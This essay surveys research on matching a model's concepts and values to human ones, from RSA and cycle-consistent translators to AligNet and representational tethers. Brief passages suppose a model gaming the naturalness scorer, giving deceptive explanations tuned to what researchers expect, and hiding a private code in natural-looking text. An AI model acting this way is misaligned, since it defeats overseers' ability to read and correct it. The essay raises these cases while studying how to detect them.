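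Anchor pairs solve the problem most directly. One known anchor pair leaves only two of the 40 matchings, the correct one and the reflection through the known value. A second pair rules out the reflection, unless the two known values are opposite each other.

Anchors also help with noise. With 15 noisy points, ABSURDIST matched 31% correctly. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave one true match full strength at the start. Accuracy rose well above 35.6%, the most it could have reached if the anchor had fixed only its own match, because each correct match supported others.

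Wrong anchors are harder to detect in a symmetric structure. If a researcher mistakenly pairs each of two model values with the human value one step past the correct one on the circle, the whole map rotates by one step and still fits perfectly. In a less regular structure, the mistake would show up as leftover error.

### More concepts and more systems

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, measured how much information structure alone provides about the correct match. They wanted to know whether a child could in principle learn what words refer to without ever hearing a word while seeing its object. They built separate sets of concept vectors from text, images and sounds. For each pair of sets, they calculated the RSA correlation for matchings with different numbers of errors, using up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy.

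More accurate matchings generally fitted better, and this relationship was stronger when there were more concepts. For text and images, the rank correlation between accuracy and fit was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. The correlation rises because each additional concept gives every other concept one more distance that can set it apart. A list of 20 values falls in the range where the correlation is weak or moderate, which is a good reason to match values together with a few hundred ordinary concepts.

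Roads and Love sampled matchings at random around a known answer, so these figures measure how much information is available, not how well a search would perform. Most of their analyses also used vectors based on people's annotations of images rather than the images themselves, which may have made the systems more alike.

With few concepts, a wrong matching can easily fit better than the correct one. If a text-based system had the positions of "fox" and "rabbit" reversed, the best fit would pair the word "fox" with pictures of rabbits. Roads and Love measured this risk with a score called alignment strength, which is 1 when no wrong matching fits better than the correct one and 0 when they all do.

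Adding the sound system to text and images raised the score from 0.50 to 0.61 for 10 concepts, but only from 0.945 to 0.954 for 59. Extra systems also partly compensated for noise. Adding noise to the image vectors lowered alignment strength from about 0.99 to 0.85, and using five noisy versions together raised it to about 0.95. ConsensusAlign similarly benefits from pooling encoders. But a third system can't break the tie between the 40 matchings if it contains the same even circle.

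The choice of concepts matters too. In the smallest sets that Roads and Love compared, alignment strength was 0.65 for the words children learn earliest and 0.53 for random words. The hardest systems to align contained concepts that were equally similar to all the others, because their distances don't distinguish them. If all 20 values were equally similar to one another, every possible matching would fit perfectly, not just 40. A broad concept such as goodness might be hard to place for this reason.

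Roads and Love also found that serious errors usually lower the RSA correlation more than minor ones. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered it by 0.16% on average, while swapping concepts from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument, lowered it by 1.31%. This is only partly reassuring, because they moved just two concepts at a time. Rotating the ideal circle by half a turn moves all 20 concepts as far as possible without lowering the correlation at all.

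### A translator that swaps red and blue

The same ambiguity affects translators trained with a round-trip penalty, like the one in vec2vec. Suppose one network, F, translates a model's activations into English, and another, G, translates the English back. The penalty pushes them towards G(F(x)) = x for every activation x, a requirement called cycle consistency.

Suppose F outputs "blue" when the model represents red and "red" when it represents blue, and G reverses the swap. F then turns the activation for a red flower into "a blue flower", and G maps that phrase back to the activation for a red flower. The round trip succeeds, but anyone reading the English would wrongly conclude that the model represents a blue flower.

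If S is the operation that swaps the two words, the faulty translators are F′ = S∘F and G′ = G∘S⁻¹, and

G′(F′(x)) = G(S⁻¹(S(F(x)))) = G(F(x)) = x.

S could be any reversible rearrangement of the English, including one that swaps "care" and "dominance". Cycle consistency can't rule out any of these translators, because it only compares the final activation with the original and doesn't test what the English in between means.

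Requiring the translator to produce natural English helps expose a wrong match. A translator that swapped "red" and "blue" would describe clear red skies and blue roses on Valentine's Day, and with enough text these oddities would reveal the swap. A swap can go unnoticed only if exchanging the two words everywhere would leave English sounding just as natural. That seems unlikely for "care" and "dominance", since "she nursed her father out of dominance" sounds strange.

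But this check needs context. "This answer expresses dominance" sounds as natural as "this answer expresses care", so a translator that produces only short labels could swap the two concepts without being caught. A capable translator might also learn to exploit the program that scores how natural the English is. Matched examples are a better safeguard because they expose clear errors, such as the translator outputting "blue" when the model is processing text about a red fire engine.

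On the ideal circle, a half turn could also satisfy all of vec2vec's penalties other than the round trip. It preserves the similarities between items. If all 20 values occur equally often, it also leaves the overall distribution of points unchanged, so the discriminators would have nothing to detect. In practice, some values come up more often than others, which could help distinguish the correct match from the half turn. But these frequencies can mislead when they differ between models and people, as they do for mentions of autonomy.

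### Do relations among concepts fix their meaning?

Whether a concept's relations are enough to identify it also depends on what concepts are. The philosopher Paul Churchland defends state-space semantics, which treats concepts as points, regions or trajectories in spaces of neural activity (Churchland, 2007, *Neurosemantics*).

Churchland's *What Happens to Reliabilism Liberated from Propositional Attitudes?* compares a concept to a point on a road map. The point represents a particular place because of its distances from everything else on the map. Its grid reference is irrelevant, since the printer could have rotated all the roads by 45 degrees relative to the grid without changing those distances. Churchland concludes that a concept gets its meaning from its place in the whole system.

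Churchland contrasts this with the view of Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor that a concept's meaning depends on what activates it. On their account, a person's concept of a dog is about dogs because dogs activate it, whatever other concepts the person has. Churchland objects that if a concept's meaning were determined by whatever regularly activates it, people could not be regularly wrong, yet many have seen a setting Sun as moving downwards past a motionless Earth.

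Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked Churchland's view in 1992. On that view, two people's concepts are alike because they occupy similar positions in the same space. Fodor and Lepore argued that the space is the same only if its dimensions have the same meaning for both people, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that two networks can be compared without matching their dimensions. In their view, two spaces represent things alike if the distances between points follow the same pattern in both, so they proposed correlating the distances within one network with those within the other. This is essentially representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced under that name ten years later. Laakso and Cottrell developed the argument further in 2000.

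One test of the method used small networks trained to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four number codes, which stood for species with different senses. Distance correlations between networks trained on the same code were above 0.87. Between networks trained on different codes, they were above 0.8 for three of the four codes and somewhat lower when the fourth was involved.

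Some of this agreement was easy to achieve because two of the codes had almost identical distances to begin with. The third code is more informative because its distances had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those of the other two. Training had therefore made the networks more alike than their inputs. But all the networks learned the same five colour labels, which would tend to make them group the samples similarly.

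Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999) disagreed in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, arguing that it had compared states of networks, not meanings. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a space of meanings are properties such as hardness or weight. Fodor and Lepore saw no reason to assume that similar patterns of neural activity have similar meanings.

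They also gave an example in which two people agree on part of a concept. Both place rocks in the same position for hardness, colour and weight, but one thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. It seems wrong to say the two share a concept of a rock just because they agree on three dimensions.

Comparing distances partly answers this example. The second person would place rocks closer to animals, so the correlation would fall if the list included some animals. But that doesn't settle how much two people can disagree and still share a concept. Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity is a poor substitute for sameness, because the respect in which two things are alike can matter a great deal. A model might have a concept close to honesty that forbids false statements but allows misleading ones. This concept could be very similar to human honesty, and the difference would still matter to anyone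 relying on the model.

Laakso and Cottrell's method also depends on a link to the world, because they paired points that the same colour sample had produced. Goldstone and Rogosky found the pairs from internal distances alone and presented this as evidence against Fodor. In their view, two people can have corresponding concepts without having identical ones. John's concept of an alligator may be similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because John's crocodile concept is a better match for Joan's.

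Goldstone and Rogosky accept that matching concepts does not reveal what the concepts mean. Their program could establish that John's mushroom concept corresponds to Joan's, but not that either is about mushrooms. They argue that relations between concepts and links to things outside the conceptual system support each other. In their simulations, using both kinds of evidence produced perfect matchings more often than using either alone, even when the total weight on the evidence was held constant.

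It is still disputed whether relations among concepts are enough to fix their content or whether links to the world are also needed. The ideal circle counts against a purely relational theory. Care and dominance have exactly the same pattern of relations in the circle, so if only those relations mattered, the two would have the same meaning. A defender of the theory could reply that no real mind consists of 20 evenly spaced values, and that in a full conceptual system care has relations that dominance lacks.

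Churchland also requires the whole system to correspond to the structure of the world, much as a map corresponds to a region. This link to the world is still based on structure, so it can leave the same ambiguity. For example, the map of a perfectly symmetric town fits the town just as well upside down. Researchers are still testing such theories. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to evaluate structural accounts of representation alongside accounts based on clustering and on shared information.

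A researcher can make progress on labelling a model's values without resolving the dispute. The human side is already linked to the world, because the participants know what care looks like. For the model, the researcher can check which stories activate each direction. If the alignment were off by a half turn, stories about people nursing sick neighbours would activate the direction labelled "dominance", so a few such stories would be enough to expose the error.

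## What follows for checking and shaping a model's values?

Suppose a researcher avoids all these errors and finds that a direction in the model maps to human fairness, that the match survives the check with stories, and that no rival concept fits better. This would show that the model represents fairness much as people do, but not that it acts on fairness. A skilled con artist has the ordinary concept of honesty and uses it to work out which lies people will believe. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, note that a chess program can encode a concept without using it.

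The layer where the match occurs also matters. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. Similarly, a map fitted to a model's early layers could find the human concept of fairness even though the model uses other concepts to make its decisions.

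Correctly matching a direction to a human concept is still useful because it yields predictions. If the direction represents fairness, strengthening it should make the model object more to a rigged lottery but not to a fair lottery with a disappointing result. A researcher can test this, but wouldn't know what to test if the direction had no label.

### Does value alignment need shared concepts?

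*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system can't learn what people value without knowing the concepts they use. If someone is standing in a bike lane without realising it, an observer who assumes they know might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

The paper develops the argument with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone's behaviour and infers their reward function, a score for how much they want each outcome. The standard method assumes that the person understands the consequences of every action. The alternative infers the person's reward function R together with their construal T̃, which is their own, possibly simplified, picture of what actions lead to:

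P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃),

where ζ is the observed behaviour.

In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but sometimes the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building that she thinks is locked. Suppose we watch three walks. On the first, the bakery is easy to reach and she goes there. On the other two, the only way there is through the building, and she goes to the restaurant. We assume she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and when she thinks she can reach only one, she goes to that one.

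| Alice prefers | Knows the building is unlocked | Probability of the three walks |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Restaurant | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | no | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | no | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard method uses only the first two rows and gives a 10% probability that Alice prefers the bakery. If all four rows are equally likely beforehand, the joint method gives 83%.

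Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. When a walker didn't know about the shortcuts and reached its preferred goal in only one maze out of three, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one. They also derived a worst-case bound on the loss from ignoring construals, which is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on future rewards. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the bound by 110.

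The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hard scenario, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that walkers might not notice the shortcuts, so the experiment shows that people can use this information, but not that they would think of it unprompted.

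"Prerequisite" is a little too strong for these results. The joint method kept an accurate map of the city and represented Alice's mistaken one alongside it. So even if a system needs to represent human concepts, it may not have to rely on them alone. The designers also gave the method both possible construals in advance. A system with nothing corresponding to Alice's construal could not have taken it into account, and looking for counterparts to human concepts is one way to find such gaps.

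*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) includes an example closer to values. Young children often think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult could agree that everyone should get an equal share and still disagree about whether a particular division is fair.

### Are values easier to learn with human-like representations?

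Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a system learns people's values faster and more safely if it judges similarity the way people do. They wrote 50 descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and people rated them from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. A simple learning program trained on 25 of the actions. It repeatedly chose one from a random selection and received that action's average human rating, with some noise, as its reward. It then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

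The program used a fixed table of similarities between the actions, taken from one of a range of language models. In the paper's theoretical version, the predicted ratings of new actions are

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y lists the known ratings, K holds the similarities among the rated actions, and K* holds those between rated and new actions. Suppose the program knows only that stealing sweets scores 40 points below neutral, and that each action has a similarity of 1 with itself. If its similarity to stealing a bicycle is 0.8, the program predicts a score 32 points below neutral for the bicycle. If the similarity is 0.1, it predicts only 4 points below and is more likely to try it.

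Programs whose tables agreed more with human similarity judgments generally did better on new actions. The rank correlation between this agreement and average reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. But it was −0.24 for the difficulty of the actions, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is performing the action.

The evidence for safer learning is less consistent. On the morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty scales, programs with more human-like tables took slightly more bad actions (those rated below 50) while learning, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.22. On the other six scales, they took fewer.

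When Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted each language model's table towards the human one, performance improved for every model, so the similarities themselves seem to produce the benefit. With a table based only on the length of the descriptions, the program took about 594 bad actions while learning about morality, compared with 38 with the human table. But the length table did better than the human one when the reward was the length of the description. Human-like similarity therefore helps with learning human judgments, but not with every task.

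The effect was much weaker when nine chat models chose the actions themselves. A model's agreement with human similarity judgments correlated at only 0.10 with its reward and −0.16 with its number of immoral actions. Most models averaged less than one immoral action, so the task was probably too easy to reveal much. In all these experiments the ratings were also the reward, so the study tests how well a system can learn values it is already rewarded for following. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment helpful but not sufficient.

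### Teaching people a machine's concept

If a model uses a concept that people lack, people may be able to learn it. Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They used optimisation to find directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from weaker alternatives. They kept those that they could teach to another AI system and that seemed to contain information absent from human games.

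Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

This evidence is promising but limited. The percentages are consistent with only 12 to 16 puzzles in each phase and, if so, the fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and the teaching did not work for every concept. A second group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions would have helped to separate the effect of those solutions from the effects of practice and puzzle difficulty.

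A similar experiment could work for values. A researcher could show people texts that activate an unlabelled direction strongly or weakly, tell them which is which, and test them on new texts. If they got better at telling the two apart, they would have learned something that tracks the direction, even without a name for it. As with colour and shape in the stitching experiments, the test texts would have to separate the concept from obvious cues. Chess players also have a reason to adopt the concept, because good moves help them win. Someone auditing a model only needs to predict what its concept favours, which doesn't require approving of it.

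### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for concepts that people and models don't share. Researchers who call a direction "sentiment" may assume that it matches the human concept, whereas a new word reminds them that it may not. The paper argues that short words are easier to reuse and combine (as "house" is in "houseboat") than long descriptions in ordinary English, even if a long enough description could do the same job.

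Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector. In one experiment they tried to capture a model's own idea of a good answer. The model generated several answers to each question and scored them, and training associated the new word with the highest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, the model scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. The gap is small, but the experiment also showed that the model often gave its lowest scores to refusals, which a developer would want to know.

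The follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model could explain such words. The researchers trained new words for seven kinds of answer in a small Gemma model, then asked it to describe the words and give synonyms. To test an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether it had the same effect. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

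| Kind of answer | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked surprisingly well, given that the training examples contained no definitions. But this test measures only an explanation's effect on the model, so an explanation can pass and still mislead a reader, as with the translator that swaps red and blue. One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and the word also shortened answers from a larger Gemini model, yet few people would guess that it meant "brief". One description of the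 word for wrong answers mentioned truncated sentences and missing words, but not factual errors.

Researchers could use the method on an unlabelled direction by training a word on answers produced with and without steering, then asking the model what the word means. They should also ask people to predict the model's behaviour in new cases from its description. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, acknowledges that nobody has yet established when such descriptions are reliable.

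### Explanation through dialogue

A single description may not be enough to explain an unfamiliar concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) suggests having the model teach the concept in conversation. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, the model tracks what the user understands and adapts its explanations. For example, a chess tutor might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then choose puzzles to address that gap.

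Checking values is probably the hardest use of this approach, because the models whose values are most in doubt also give the least trustworthy explanations. Kim and colleagues accept that other methods may be better for high-stakes checks on models that could be deceptive. They also expect evaluation to be difficult, because each user's replies change how the explanation proceeds.

Researchers could make it harder for a model to deceive them by questioning it while altering its activations. For example, they might strengthen a direction that maps to loyalty, ask the model why its advice has changed, and compare its explanation with how its choices changed. An inconsistency would be a reason to investigate further, but a consistent explanation would be weaker evidence because a capable model could work out what the researchers expect to hear.

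### Training a model to judge similarity as people do

Developers can train the model to organise its concepts as people do, instead of teaching people the model's concepts. AligNet, a method from Google DeepMind, does this for vision models. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example of how models and people differ. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

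The human judgments in THINGS cover too few images to retrain a large model directly. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), the researchers therefore fitted a linear adapter to one strong vision model so that it imitated those judgments. This "teacher" then judged a much larger set of images, and the researchers trained other models to reproduce its results. For each set of three images, the training minimises

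Σ p log(p / q),

where p is the teacher's probability that a given pair is the most similar, q is the other model's, and the sum covers the three possible pairs. A second penalty keeps the model's weights close to their original values, so that it doesn't forget what it has already learned.

In a test on new judgments from 473 people, the models' agreement with the majority choice rose from 36–57% to 66–69% for images from broadly different categories. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others only 62% of the time. A model trained on pooled judgments can predict the majority better than a typical individual does, so the higher scores don't make the models more human than people. Gains were smaller for fine distinctions within a category, and one model that was already close to the human level did not improve.

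Training made the models' representations more similar to human ones and also more useful for tasks other than judging similarity. When the models had to learn each new category from one labelled image, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

A version for values would need similarity judgments about actions, and people would disagree about actions more than about foxes and starfish. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that judgments may vary between individuals and cultures, and that perfect agreement with people may be undesirable because human judgment is flawed. If most people overlook a kind of unfairness, training on their judgments could teach a model to overlook it too.

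### Passing a model's activations through human language

A more ambitious proposal, known as representational tethers, would require a model's activations to survive translation into human terms. If F again translates an activation x into human terms and G translates it back, developers would train the model to minimise something like

L_task + a‖G(F(x)) − x‖² − b log P(F(x)),

where L_task is the ordinary training loss and P(F(x)) is the probability of the translation as ordinary human language. The weights a and b set the importance of the other two terms. The first is the round-trip penalty, which rewards faithfulness, and the second rewards naturalness.

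Faithfulness and naturalness can conflict. A translator could write any activation as a long string of "yes" and "no", which would be faithful but unreadable. It could also turn every activation into "It was a pleasant afternoon", which would be natural but lose the information. The hope is that training would lead the model to use concepts that people can express both faithfully and naturally. The human data could also be brain recordings, but written language is more practical because there is far more of it and people can read the result.

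In the strictest version, the model continues its computation from G(F(x)) instead of x. Information lost in translation could then no longer affect later layers, at least through that part of the network. This addresses a weakness of an ordinary label, which may describe a representation that the model doesn't use.

But the model could still hide a private code in natural-looking sentences. It might also need a textbook's worth of writing to express one second of computation. Limiting the length would make the text easier to check but could prevent the model from using ideas that people can't express briefly, including useful ones. The proposal included no experiments, so we don't know how much it would reduce a model's abilities.

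### Would the training change behaviour or only the measurement?

Training a model to have more human-like representations could raise its similarity score without changing its choices, much as researchers have manipulated a network's CKA scores with little effect on its accuracy. A language model could learn a human-like arrangement of value concepts in the layer that developers measure, while its decisions still depend on something else.

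A model can also behave acceptably without having human-like geometry. Instruction tuning, which is meant to improve behaviour, weakened the match between value directions and the Schwartz circle.

AligNet's models improved on tasks that did not involve similarity judgments, which is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. However, these tests fitted a new classifier to the representations, so they measured what was easy to learn from the representations, not what the original models would have chosen to do. In the study by Wynn and colleagues, more human-like similarities did change the learning program's choices, but the program had no other way to generalise from one action to another. A large language model has many other ways to generalise, so it could gain human-like representations in one layer without relying on them.

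A developer can test for this by training on similarity judgments about some actions and then examining the model's decisions about others, such as acts that are legal but unfair. The developer should also remove or strengthen the newly trained directions and check that the decisions change as expected. If the model agrees more with people's similarity judgments but its decisions stay the same, the training has mostly changed the measurement. Even if the decisions improve, the similarity score is no longer independent evidence about the model's values, so an outside auditor would need human judgments and tests that the developer did not use in training.
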